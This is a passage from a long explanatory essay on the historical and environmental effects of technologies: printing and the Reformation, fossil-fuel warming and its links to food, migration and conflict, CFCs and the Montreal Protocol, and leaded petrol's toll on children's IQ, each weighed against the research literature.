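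Printing had produced nothing similar in East Asia. Korean printers used metal type decades before Gutenberg, and the oldest surviving book made with it dates from 1377. Clemson University's *Medieval (about 476AD-1600's)* attributes the difference to the Chinese script, which required thousands of characters where Latin or German needed a few dozen. The script can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese printers carved entire pages into wooden blocks and sold books in large numbers without type. China also had no single church whose claim to doctrinal authority pamphlets could challenge. In Korea the royal court controlled most of the metal type, whereas European printers worked for profit under many rival governments.

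Print was not always necessary for a religious revolt either. The followers of Jan Hus, a Bohemian reformer whom a Church council burned in 1415, won concessions from the Church two decades before anyone in Europe could print a pamphlet, though their movement stayed largely in Bohemia. The historian Paul Dover argues on the History Unplugged Podcast that cheap paper and large numbers of handwritten documents would have transformed Europe even without Gutenberg. Manuscripts probably could have sustained a religious revolt somewhere in Germany, but it is much harder to see how they could have spread one across the Empire within a year or two.

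### How long Europe took to adapt

Historians disagree about whether print itself made texts more reliable, and the explanation of how Europe learned to live with print depends partly on the answer. Elizabeth Eisenstein, in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), argued that print made texts stable. Each scribe added new mistakes, whereas readers in different cities could own the same printed edition, compare notes and send the printer corrections. Adrian Johns, in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), replied that early printed books were often pirated, altered or carelessly made. In 1631, for example, the king's printers in London produced a Bible that left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery. Johns argued that buyers had no good reason to trust a printed book until printers, booksellers and scholars had built up rules and reputations.

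Johns is more persuasive about the first two centuries. Identical copies made errors easier to correct, but people still had to correct them, and accurate copying did not make the claims in a book like the *Malleus* true. Johns also argues that the culture of handwritten copying lasted well over a century after the press arrived. Rubin answers that this does not weaken the case for print's role in the Reformation, because that case rests on how much faster a press could copy a text than a scribe could.

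Governments first tried to regain control. Basel issued an ordinance for its printers in 1553, about a century after Gutenberg's first Bible, and at least 24 more followed in the Empire's free cities, many with censorship rules, according to Primary Sources on Copyright. Rome published its first general list of forbidden books in 1559. England required licences, with interruptions, until Parliament let the law lapse in 1695. Licensing protected rulers and established printers more than readers, and it could not restore a single religious authority while neighbouring territories printed the banned books.

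Toleration took longer to work. In 1555, 38 years after Luther's theses, the Peace of Augsburg let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his own territory. Ordinary subjects had little choice except to conform or leave. The peace also excluded Calvinists, whose numbers were growing, and it did not prevent the war that began in 1618. According to *Adopting a New Religion* (2017), the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 restored the religious boundaries of 1624 and barred rulers from imposing changes after that. A lasting settlement in the Empire thus came 131 years after the theses. In 1685 France withdrew the toleration it had granted Protestants in 1598, and in 1689 England let most Protestant dissenters, but not Catholics, worship freely.

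Scholars built their own ways of deciding what to believe. London's Royal Society, founded in 1660, had experiments performed in front of its members. The first learned journals appeared in Paris and London in 1665, some 210 years after Gutenberg's Bible. The journals' founders wanted to share discoveries quickly, not to repair damage from printing, but the journals gave readers a reason to trust some printed claims above others, which is roughly what Johns thinks print had lacked.

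These institutions replaced the Church's old authority rather than restoring it. States took over the settling of religious disputes, and learned societies became judges of knowledge about nature. This took a long time, and people born in Germany around 1600 suffered heavily in the Thirty Years' War before the change was complete.

The gains from print began long before these settlements. Cheaper books helped raise literacy in the following centuries, particularly in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran find that the Reformation increased the number of German-language schools in Protestant cities with presses, compared with Catholic ones. Science benefited in both Catholic and Protestant areas. At Italian universities, which stayed Catholic, the median professor earned about the same as a skilled worker before printing and about twice as much afterwards.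 Dittmar finds that professors of subjects such as astronomy and anatomy gained the most. Their pay began to rise in the 1470s, about four decades before the Reformation.

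## Fossil fuels, CFCs and the atmosphere

Fossil fuels and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, did damage as a by-product of ordinary use, whereas the damage from muskets and pamphlets depended on what people chose to do with them. Carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas is warming the planet, while CFCs thinned the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFC production, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Carbon dioxide emissions, however, are heading for a record in 2026.

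### How carbon dioxide warms the planet

Sunlight warms the ground, which gives off heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide (CO2) absorbs some of this radiation and sends part of it back down. When people add CO2 to the air, heat escapes to space from higher up, where the air is colder and radiates less. The Earth then takes in more energy than it gives off, and warms until the two balance again.

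The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out in 1896 how much a change in CO2 would alter the temperature, and later wrote that people in cold countries would benefit from the warming. Measurements since then have made other causes of the warming very unlikely. A brighter sun would heat the upper atmosphere as well as the ground, but the upper atmosphere has cooled, as expected if CO2 is the cause. The added carbon also has the chemical signature of long-dead plants.

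How much the planet warms depends mainly on the total amount of CO2 that people have ever emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, estimated in *Climate Change 2021* that every 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45 °C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. People will emit about 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, including from deforestation, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Ten years at that rate would add

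10 × 43.3 × 0.45 / 1,000 ≈ 0.19 °C

or anything from 0.12 to 0.27 °C across the likely range. Methane and other gases would add to this.

Warming rises almost linearly with cumulative CO2 emissions because opposing effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne of CO2 traps slightly less heat than the one before, since the gas already in the air absorbs most of the radiation at the wavelengths CO2 absorbs best. But as emissions mount, forests and oceans take up a smaller share of each tonne, and the ocean absorbs heat more slowly.

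Cutting emissions therefore slows the warming, but the warming won't stop until emissions end. Even then, temperatures would stay near their peak for centuries, because much of the CO2 would remain in the air. Machines and other new removal methods now take less CO2 out of the air in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes, the Global Carbon Project estimates.

Fossil CO2 emissions will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, largely because the conflict with Iran disrupted oil supplies. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia still push total emissions to a record. But the total grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% in the decade before.

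### The climate that farming depends on

People as intelligent as those alive today lived through the last ice age, but farming took hold only in the Holocene, the stable period that followed, when it began independently in several parts of the world. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001) that the ice-age climate was too dry and changeable for farming, and that the air held too little CO2 for plants to grow well. Greenland sometimes warmed by around 10 °C within decades. A community that had spent generations learning to grow a plant could have found that it no longer suited the local weather.

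The timing fits this argument. Archaeologists have found signs that people beside the Sea of Galilee were sowing wild cereals about 23,000 years ago, but this apparent exception fits too, because the experiment seems to have led nowhere. Still, the argument doesn't show how much change modern farming could withstand, because the present warming is taking the world towards a hotter climate with more CO2 rather than back to an ice age, and farmers now have irrigation, plant breeders and world trade.

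*Future of the human climate niche* (Xu, Kohler, Lenton and colleagues, 2020) compared where people live now with where they lived 500 and 6,000 years ago. In all three periods, people were concentrated in much the same narrow range of climates, with average annual temperatures around 13 °C. The paper projected that one to three billion people could be living outside the historical range by 2070 if nobody moved, depending on emissions and population growth. *Quantifying the human cost of global warming* (Lenton, Xu and colleagues, 2023) estimated that climate change had already put more than 600 million people outside it, and that 2.7 °C of warming by the end of the century would raise the figure to between 22% and 39% of humanity.

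Maps like these record where people have lived, which also depends on rivers, good soil, trade and freedom from disease, so they are an imperfect guide to where people can live. Singapore averages about 28 °C and is among the richest places on Earth, though it depends on air conditioning and imported food. A farmer in Niger can rely on neither. The studies are therefore more useful for showing who will have to adapt than for predicting who will fail to adapt.

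### The climate in 2026

From January to September 2026, the world was about 1.47 °C warmer than in 1850–1900, according to the *State of the Climate Update* (2026) from WMO, the UN's weather agency. El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years, was on course to reach record strength by December. It releases heat that the ocean has stored, so part of the present peak should pass when El Niño ends. It adds no heat to the planet, as WMO's secretary-general, Celeste Saulo, explained in *El Niño to push 2026 among hottest years on record* (Trapnell, 2026).

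Pan Yinru (2026), of the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the EU's Copernicus climate service puts the chance that average warming in 2026 will exceed 1.5 °C at more than 99%. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to try to keep warming below that level, but the limit applies to the long-term average, so a single year above 1.5 °C does not break it. The long-term average will soon exceed 1.5 °C too. The Global Carbon Project calculates that the world can emit only another 150 billion tonnes of CO₂ before that happens, less than four years of current emissions.

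Extreme weather is already killing large numbers of people. Jung Jong-oh (2026), of the South Korean news site inews24, reports early estimates for 2026 that include more than 30,000 deaths from heat, drought and wildfire in Europe, and over 1,300 in Nepal after a glacier collapsed. This damage is severe, but it is not a breakdown, because farms and cities in the affected countries still do what people rely on them for.

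The *planetary boundaries*, nine limits on human pressure on the planet that Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009, are a wider and more contested measure. Humanity has crossed seven of them, according to *Planetary Health Check 2026* (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Globaïa, 2026). Four of the seven, including climate change and the loss of living nature, are in what the researchers call the high-risk zone (Sangomla, *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, 2026). Only ozone depletion and airborne particles have improved over the past decade (We Don't Have Time, *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken*, 2026).

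Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist (2012) objected in *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis* that six of the nine boundaries have no known global threshold. Overuse of fresh water in Spain, for example, has little effect on Canada. Even the climate boundary, 350 parts per million of CO2, is a cautious choice rather than a point where abrupt change begins. The world passed it in the late 1980s and is now at 427.7. Rockström and colleagues said from the start that they had placed the boundaries at the safe end of a range of uncertainty, which required a judgement about how much risk to accept. The number of boundaries crossed, seven, is therefore a poor guide to how close any society is to breakdown. The count was also seven in *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Kitzmann, Caesar and colleagues, 2025). The trend in each measure is more useful than the total, because pressure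 on all seven has kept rising while the count has stayed the same.

### From heat to hunger, migration and war

Heat could bring down a government by ruining harvests, which raises food prices, displaces people and causes conflict. Researchers know a great deal about how heat affects harvests and food prices, but very little about how these effects could topple a government.

Very high temperatures reduce harvests. Wolfram Schlenker and Michael Roberts (2009), in *Nonlinear temperature effects indicate severe damages to U.S. crop yields*, found that American maize yields increase with temperature up to 29 °C and fall sharply above that. In *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*, Andrew Hultgren and colleagues (2025) estimated that, even with farmers' efforts to adapt, each degree of global warming cuts food production by about 120 calories per person per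 day, or 4.4% of what people need. Total harvests may still grow as seeds and machinery improve, but they will be smaller than they would have been without warming.

Poor harvests raise food prices, and governments can raise them much further by restricting exports. In 2010 heat and drought destroyed around a third of Russia's grain crop. Russia banned grain exports, and wheat became more expensive for importers thousands of kilometres away. Pan cites a Bloomberg Economics forecast that drought during the current El Niño could add nearly 2 percentage points to consumer price inflation in countries such as Indonesia and the Philippines.

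In *The migration response to increasing temperatures* (2016), Cristina Cattaneo and Giovanni Peri found that warming increased emigration from middle-income countries but reduced it from the poorest, where people could no longer afford to leave. Syria is the best-known example of climate-driven migration, but it is disputed. In *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent and implications of the recent Syrian drought* (2015), Colin Kelley and colleagues linked the civil war to a drought that they said had driven as many as 1.5 million people from the countryside to the cities. Jan Selby and colleagues replied in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited* (2017) that this figure had little support and that nobody had shown that the migrants helped start the uprising. The government had also cut fuel and fertiliser subsidies, which hurt the same farmers.

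To study conflict directly, economists compare the same place in hotter and cooler years, because a country's history and ethnic divisions barely change from year to year, while the weather varies more or less at random. In *Warming increases the risk of civil war in Africa*, Marshall Burke, Edward Miguel and colleagues (2009) found that a year 1 °C warmer than usual raised the chance of civil war by 4.5 percentage points, an increase of about half. Halvard Buhaug (2010) replied in *Climate not to blame for African civil wars* that the effect disappeared under other reasonable definitions of civil war.

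*Quantifying the influence of climate on human conflict* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013) pooled 60 studies. Conflict between groups rose by 14%, and violence between individuals by 4%, when a place was hotter or had more extreme rainfall by an amount that occurs in roughly one year in six. A 10% chance of fighting between groups would thus become 11.4%. Buhaug and other critics objected that the pooled studies measured very different things, from riots to the fall of dynasties, and were not independent.

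El Niño provides a cleaner natural experiment, because nobody can cause one and it affects some countries far more than others. Hsiang, Kyle Meng and Mark Cane (2011), in *Civil conflicts are associated with the global climate*, found that the yearly chance of a new civil conflict in the affected countries was about 3% in the coolest phase of the cycle and about 6% in El Niño years, while the chance elsewhere hardly changed. The result is worrying for 2027, though a sudden shock may be harder to cope with than the same warming spread over decades.

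Katharine Mach, Caroline Kraan, Neil Adger and colleagues interviewed 11 specialists from both camps, including Burke and Buhaug, for *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), and then had them debate as a group. The specialists agreed that climate had affected organised armed conflict within countries. Their estimates of its share of the risk over the past century ran from 3% to 20%, and they thought poverty, weak government, inequality between groups and recent violence mattered more. They put the chance that climate would substantially increase the risk of conflict at 13% in a world 2 °C warmer and 26% at 4 °C. These are opinions about conditions no modern state has faced, but it is reassuring that people who had argued in print for a decade agreed on this much.

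State failure is the hardest step to study, because few states fail and each fails for many reasons. In *The causality analysis of climate change and large-scale human crisis*, David Zhang and colleagues (2011) found that as Europe grew colder between about 1560 and 1660, harvests shrank, grain prices rose, and wars and epidemics followed. The Thirty Years' War fell in this period. The cold probably made it deadlier but is very unlikely to have started it, and most European states survived.

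A long chain can be unlikely even when several of its links are strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extreme heat has a 90% chance of ruining a harvest, that this has an 80% chance of causing a price crisis, and that the chances for mass migration, war and state failure are then 50%, 20% and 10%. The chance that one hot season brings down the state is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.7%

That would still be alarming if it applied to fifty countries every few years. The calculation also omits more direct routes to instability, such as food riots that topple a government without any migration.

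### What warming costs

Estimates of economic damage differ enormously. William Nordhaus (2017), in *Revisiting the social cost of carbon*, assumed that 3 °C of warming would cost 2.1% of the world's income. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz (2024), in *The economic commitment of climate change* (*Nature*), compared weather and economic growth in more than 1,600 regions. They concluded that the world was already on course to lose 19% of its income within 26 years, whatever happened to emissions in the meantime. Central banks used the work in scenarios for testing the financial system.

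Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Hsiang then found that faulty data for Uzbekistan had driven much of the result. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Christof Schötz showed that the team had also understated the uncertainty by treating neighbouring regions as independent. Kotz and colleagues corrected the data, changed parts of their method, and arrived at a loss of 17% for mid-century. In December 2025 they retracted the paper because the changes were too large for a correction. The new figure is close to the old one, but the original result's heavy dependence on Uzbekistan should lower confidence in this whole way of estimating damage.

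Other estimates are also disputed. In *A $28 Trillion Mistake* (November 2026), Roger Pielke alleged major errors in two papers by Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin on the cost of heatwaves, and called for journals to retract both. Pielke is a longstanding critic of high damage estimates, but he built on a reanalysis by the statisticians Abraham Wyner and Ryan Brill and released his data and code. Errors can also make estimates too low. Most projections add the same average yearly warming to every day, although some seasons warm faster than others. In *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner find that correcting this increases the estimated damage to growth around mid-century by about 16%. A review by more than 70 scientists also concluded that the costs are higher than people had thought, according to *Rising emissions have locked-in future climate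 impacts* (2026) from PIK, the institute where Kotz and colleagues did their work.

Even the larger estimates do not imply a collapse, because they measure losses against a future economy that is richer than today's. An economy that grows by 2% a year will be 64% bigger after 25 years. If it were then 17% smaller than that, it would still be about 36% bigger than today. But outcomes are much worse than the average in hot, poor countries, and models fitted to past weather cannot account for events that have never happened.

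### *Climate Endgame* and its critics

Kemp and colleagues wrote *Climate Endgame* because they thought researchers were neglecting those events. In their view, IPCC reports gave too little space to warming above 3 °C given how likely it was. They listed four ways in which climate change could kill on a huge scale: famine, extreme weather, war and infectious disease. They argued that nobody could rule out a catastrophe, though they did not claim that one was probable. Their reasons were that the climate may be more sensitive to CO2 than most models assume and that several disasters could strike at once.

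Matthew Burgess, Pielke and Justin Ritchie (2022) replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, pointing out that thousands of papers already used a scenario in which the world burns far more coal than now seems plausible. Both sides have a point. Researchers have often studied how crops or coastlines would fare under extreme emissions, but much less often how a government or a food market would fail. The slowdown in emissions since then supports Burgess and colleagues on the scenarios. Current policies point to between 2.5 and 3 °C of warming by 2100, though warming could still exceed that if the climate is more sensitive than expected.

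Warming would probably have to go far beyond 3 °C for heat alone to end civilisation. In *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber (2010) calculated when the air would become so hot and humid that a healthy person resting in the shade would die within hours. This would begin to happen in some regions at about 7 °C of global warming, and in most places where people now live at 11 or 12 °C. Later experiments on volunteers suggest that the human body fails at lower heat and humidity than they assumed, so these figures are probably too high, but 3 °C is still far below them. John Halstead (2022), in *Climate Change and Longtermism*, also thinks warming is very unlikely to destroy civilisation directly, and worries more that it could help cause a war between great powers.

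The best argument in *Climate Endgame* concerns crises that coincide, such as harvests failing on several continents in the same year while exporting countries stop selling food abroad. A nuclear war would damage harvests much faster than warming can, because its smoke could block sunlight within weeks.

### The ozone hole

Thomas Midgley, an American engineer who had already introduced leaded petrol, led the team that developed CFCs as a refrigerant in 1928. Earlier refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs were non-flammable, non-toxic and largely unreactive, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foam and air conditioners.

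Because CFCs react with so little, they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, more than 10 kilometres above the ground. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* that ultraviolet light would break them apart there and release chlorine (Cl), which destroys ozone (O₃):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the ozone treaties, explains that less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

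Manufacturers called this speculation because nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 anyway. In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as likely errors. Molina and Rowland were right about the danger but did not foresee where it would appear. Their theory left out the clouds that form in the extreme cold above Antarctica. According to NOAA (2026), the US weather and oceans agency, reactions on the cloud particles speed up the destruction of ozone.

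Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had published the decisive evidence. That evidence came from research flights the same month, which found that ozone fell sharply wherever chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose. The original treaty only halved CFC production. Governments strengthened it in 1990 and 1992, and richer countries stopped making CFCs for most uses by 1996. The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

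In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) modelled a world without the treaty, in which CFC production grew by 3% a year. By 2065 two-thirds of the world's ozone had gone, and fair-skinned people in a city such as Washington would have burned after about five minutes in the summer sun. Paul Young, Anna Harper and colleagues (2021) included plants in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*. In their model, ultraviolet damage left plants absorbing less CO2, and CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the world ended the century about 2.5 °C hotter than it would have been with the treaty. These results are a better guide to how much harm CFCs could have done than to what the treaty achieved, which they exaggerate because governments would surely have acted at some point before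 2065.

The size of the ozone hole still varies greatly with the weather. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). NOAA ranked the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years, after strong polar winds enlarged the area of cold air. The 2026 hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had stayed at their 2000 peak.

According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), also covers how ozone would respond if governments tried to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Its full text is due at the end of 2026.

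Recovery may take longer than the 2022 dates suggest. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories turn into other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues found that emissions from this source are delaying the recovery (*Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, 2026). Together with debris from spacecraft, these emissions could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

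### Why CFCs were easier to replace

A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, so negotiators had few firms to deal with. One American firm, DuPont, made about a quarter. It had resisted regulation for years, but it came to support an international treaty in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements.

Most of those replacements were not ready in 1987. Companies had slowed their research earlier in the decade because nobody would pay more for a new gas while CFCs remained legal. The treaty guaranteed a market for substitutes, and companies then developed them. Manufacturers moved first to HCFCs, which harm ozone less than CFCs do, and then to HFCs, which do not harm ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to cut HFCs too. Those cuts should avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone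 Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

The harm was also easy to picture. Newspapers could print a satellite image of the hole, and voters already feared skin cancer. Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites official American estimates from the time that put the cost to the United States at about 21 billion dollars and the benefits in the trillions. Given those estimates, it made sense for the United States to act even if no other country did.

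Members of the treaty stopped trading CFCs with countries outside it, and later stopped importing goods from them that contained the gases, such as refrigerators. Once the largest markets had joined, countries that stayed out lost customers. Māori tribes had no such way to punish a neighbour who bought muskets. Poorer countries also got extra time and money. In November 2026 members agreed on 695 million dollars for 2027–2029, almost half of it unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

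Scientists can also catch cheating by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. But members still cannot explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant, than countries report releasing.

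Fossil fuels lack most of these advantages. They supply around four-fifths of the world's energy, so almost everyone uses them, and some governments depend on the income. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone else. In 2024 rich countries promised to lead in raising 300 billion dollars a year by 2035 to help poorer ones deal with climate change, over a thousand times the ozone fund's yearly budget. The harm is now fairly easy to see, but a flood has several causes, and the worst effects of a tonne of CO2 come long after people have used the electricity.

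The climate treaties also carry no trade penalties and need broad agreement among nearly 200 countries, including oil exporters. In *The Fossil-Fuel Endgame Doesn’t Require a COP Consensus*, Wagner calls the UN talks of November 2026 a failure and asks whether a smaller group of willing countries could use policy to speed up the move away from fossil fuels. The European Union has begun something like this by charging importers of steel, cement and a few other goods for the carbon emitted in making them.

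Substitutes for fossil fuels are starting to emerge, but the other advantages that helped countries phase out CFCs are still missing. Carbon Brief reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the additional emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise cause. If they offset all of these, fossil emissions would stop growing. The CO2 already in the air would remain, whereas most of the CFCs will break down within a century or two.

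## Leaded petrol and children's intelligence

Thomas Midgley, whose team later developed CFCs, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Companies began adding it to petrol in 1922, and by the 1970s virtually every country used it. Children absorbed some of the lead, which harmed their developing brains. Leaded petrol is the clearest case of a technology lowering a population's cognitive capacity. Americans born in the late 1960s probably lost an average of about 5 IQ points to lead from petrol and other sources. There is much less evidence that the loss made any society unstable.

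### From the exhaust pipe to the brain

A petrol engine gets more power from its fuel if the piston squeezes the mixture of petrol and air harder before the spark. If it squeezes too hard, some of the mixture explodes at the wrong moment. Drivers hear this as knocking, and it can damage the engine. Adding lead to the petrol prevented knocking cheaply. Alcohol also worked, but only in much larger amounts, and no company could own it.

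American cars were emitting about 200,000 tons of lead a year by the early 1970s, mostly in cities, according to Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. Children breathed it in, and they also swallowed it, because lead settled in the dust and soil they played in. They absorb up to half of the lead they swallow, compared with about 8% for adults, according to research that Reyes (2007) cites in *Environmental Policy as Social Policy?*

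Lead resembles calcium, which nerve cells need to grow and send signals. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) explains that lead can take calcium's place in the body, and that it crosses both the placenta and the blood-brain barrier. In a young brain, it disrupts the connections forming between nerve cells. Bones also store lead and can release it decades later during pregnancy, so lead that a girl absorbs may eventually reach her own child.

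The best-known estimate of the harm comes from Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005), in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*. They pooled seven studies that had followed 1,333 children from infancy in the United States, Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia. They allowed for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight, and how stimulating the home was. The first few micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) appeared to do the most harm.

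| Rise in blood lead (µg/dL) | IQ points lost | Points lost per µg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 | 0.51 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

These losses follow a logarithmic curve, so each doubling of blood lead lowers IQ by the same 1.9 points. Going from 5 to 10 µg/dL therefore does as much harm as going from 10 to 20. The biological reason is uncertain, but a little lead may disrupt the brain's most sensitive processes, leaving less for further lead to disrupt.

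The steep start of the curve is also its least certain part, because only 103 of the children had always stayed below 7.5 µg/dL. A natural experiment in Glasgow provides evidence against the steep start. *Life Unleaded* (Higney, 2023) compared siblings who grew up before and after the city treated its water to reduce lead. School results improved in areas with many lead pipes but not in areas with few. This does not refute the curve, because school results are not IQ scores and a small improvement is easy to miss. But it is a reason to be more confident about the harm to heavily exposed children than about the harm from traces of lead.

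### 824 million IQ points

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how much lead had lowered the intelligence of Americans alive in 2015. They used national health surveys that tested the blood of 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. No comparable surveys exist for earlier years, so they worked out how blood lead varied with the use of leaded petrol between 1976 and 1993, and used that relationship to estimate blood lead back to 1940. They then sorted each year's children into seven bands of blood lead, multiplied the number in each band by the loss per child that Lanphear and colleagues' results implied, and added up the losses.

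The total loss was 824 million IQ points, or an average of 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points, followed by those born between 1971 and 1975, who lost 5.7. Nearly everyone in both groups had more than 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood as a small child. American health officials now recommend action at 3.5 µg/dL.

The surveys began in 1976, so the figure of 5.9 points is based entirely on inferred blood lead levels. The inference assumes that lead in petrol and lead in blood were related in the same way before 1976 as afterwards. That may be wrong, because the United States was also restricting lead in paint and plumbing while it removed lead from petrol, and those restrictions caused some of the fall in blood lead. For the same reason, the 824 million points include losses from paint and pipes.

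Other evidence suggests that the inferred levels are roughly right. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) found that blood lead fell in every country examined after lead was removed from petrol, though in a few places, such as Christchurch in New Zealand, it had begun to fall earlier. Chen and colleagues report that American screening programmes between 1972 and 1975 found more than 40 µg/dL in 11% of children. Screening tends to target children at risk, so this figure overstates the national share, but it makes it unlikely that the problem McFarland and colleagues describe is just a product of their extrapolation.

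The borrowed dose-response curve is a bigger weakness. It relates IQ to blood lead at around the time of the IQ test, mostly between the ages of five and seven. The surveys measured blood lead in younger children, who usually have higher levels, so the estimated IQ loss may be too high. Sell, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying uncertainty*, also point to errors in the 2005 analysis, including wrongly converted blood readings from one of the seven studies. They pooled twelve later estimates, one of them from a reanalysis of the same children, and found a loss of 2.3 to 2.5 IQ points for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of blood lead, compared with the 2.7 points Lanphear and colleagues found in 2005. Their own figure may be too high, because the least precise studies tended to report the largest effects.

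If the losses shrink in proportion, the average loss for Americans alive in 2015 falls from 2.6 points to between 2.2 and 2.4, and the loss for those born in 1966–70 falls from 5.9 to a little over 5. Even at the low end of Sell and colleagues' uncertainty range, the worst-affected group would have lost more than 2 points. The loss was clearly large, although the exact total is uncertain.

### What five points do at the extremes

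Nobody would notice that a particular child had lost 5 IQ points. The effect is easier to see at the two ends of the scale. IQ tests have an average score of 100 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 15 points, and the scores roughly follow a bell-shaped normal curve. A score of 70 is normally two standard deviations below the average. If the average drops to 95, it is only 1.67 below:

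(70 − 100) / 15 = −2

(70 − 95) / 15 ≈ −1.67

A score of 130 moves from 2 to 2.33 standard deviations above the average. The normal curve then gives the share of people beyond each score.

| Average IQ | Below 70 | Above 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 95 | 4.8% | 1.0% |

A 5-point fall in average IQ more than doubles the share of people below 70, the usual threshold for intellectual disability, and cuts the share above 130 by more than half. About 20.8 million Americans born between 1966 and 1970 were alive in 2015. In a group that size, roughly 520,000 more people would score below 70 and 270,000 fewer would score above 130.

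This calculation subtracts the same 5 IQ points from everyone, but real exposure was uneven. About 7% of Americans born between 1966 and 1975 had more than 30 µg/dL of lead in their blood and lost 7.4 points on average, enough to take someone from 77 to below 70. In the late 1970s, Black children aged three to five averaged 20.8 µg/dL and white children 14.9. The extra disability therefore probably fell more heavily on Black families, who on average had less money to cope with it.

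### Lead and the fall of Rome

The Romans extracted silver by smelting lead-rich ore, which released lead into the air. In *Pan-European atmospheric lead pollution, enhanced blood lead levels, and cognitive decline*, McConnell, Chellman and colleagues (2025) measured the fallout in three Arctic ice cores, whose layers record it year by year. They used a model of the atmosphere to estimate emissions from the ice measurements, and then to estimate how much lead was in the air that people breathed across the empire. Nobody knows how much lead each mine released, so they ran the model once with all the lead coming from Rio Tinto, a huge mining district in Spain, and once with equal amounts from every known mine.

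Either way, the estimate was similar. Small children would have had about 2.4 µg/dL more lead in their blood than the roughly 1 µg/dL that was normal in the Stone Age, which would have lowered their IQ by 2.5 to 3 points. At these levels, the estimated effect of each extra unit of lead is largest and least certain. The estimate also leaves out lead from water pipes, cookware and sweetened wine. Tooth enamel from 173 Roman-era burials suggests that many people did absorb more, although converting the enamel readings into blood levels gives results as high as 1,800 µg/dL, far more than anyone could survive.

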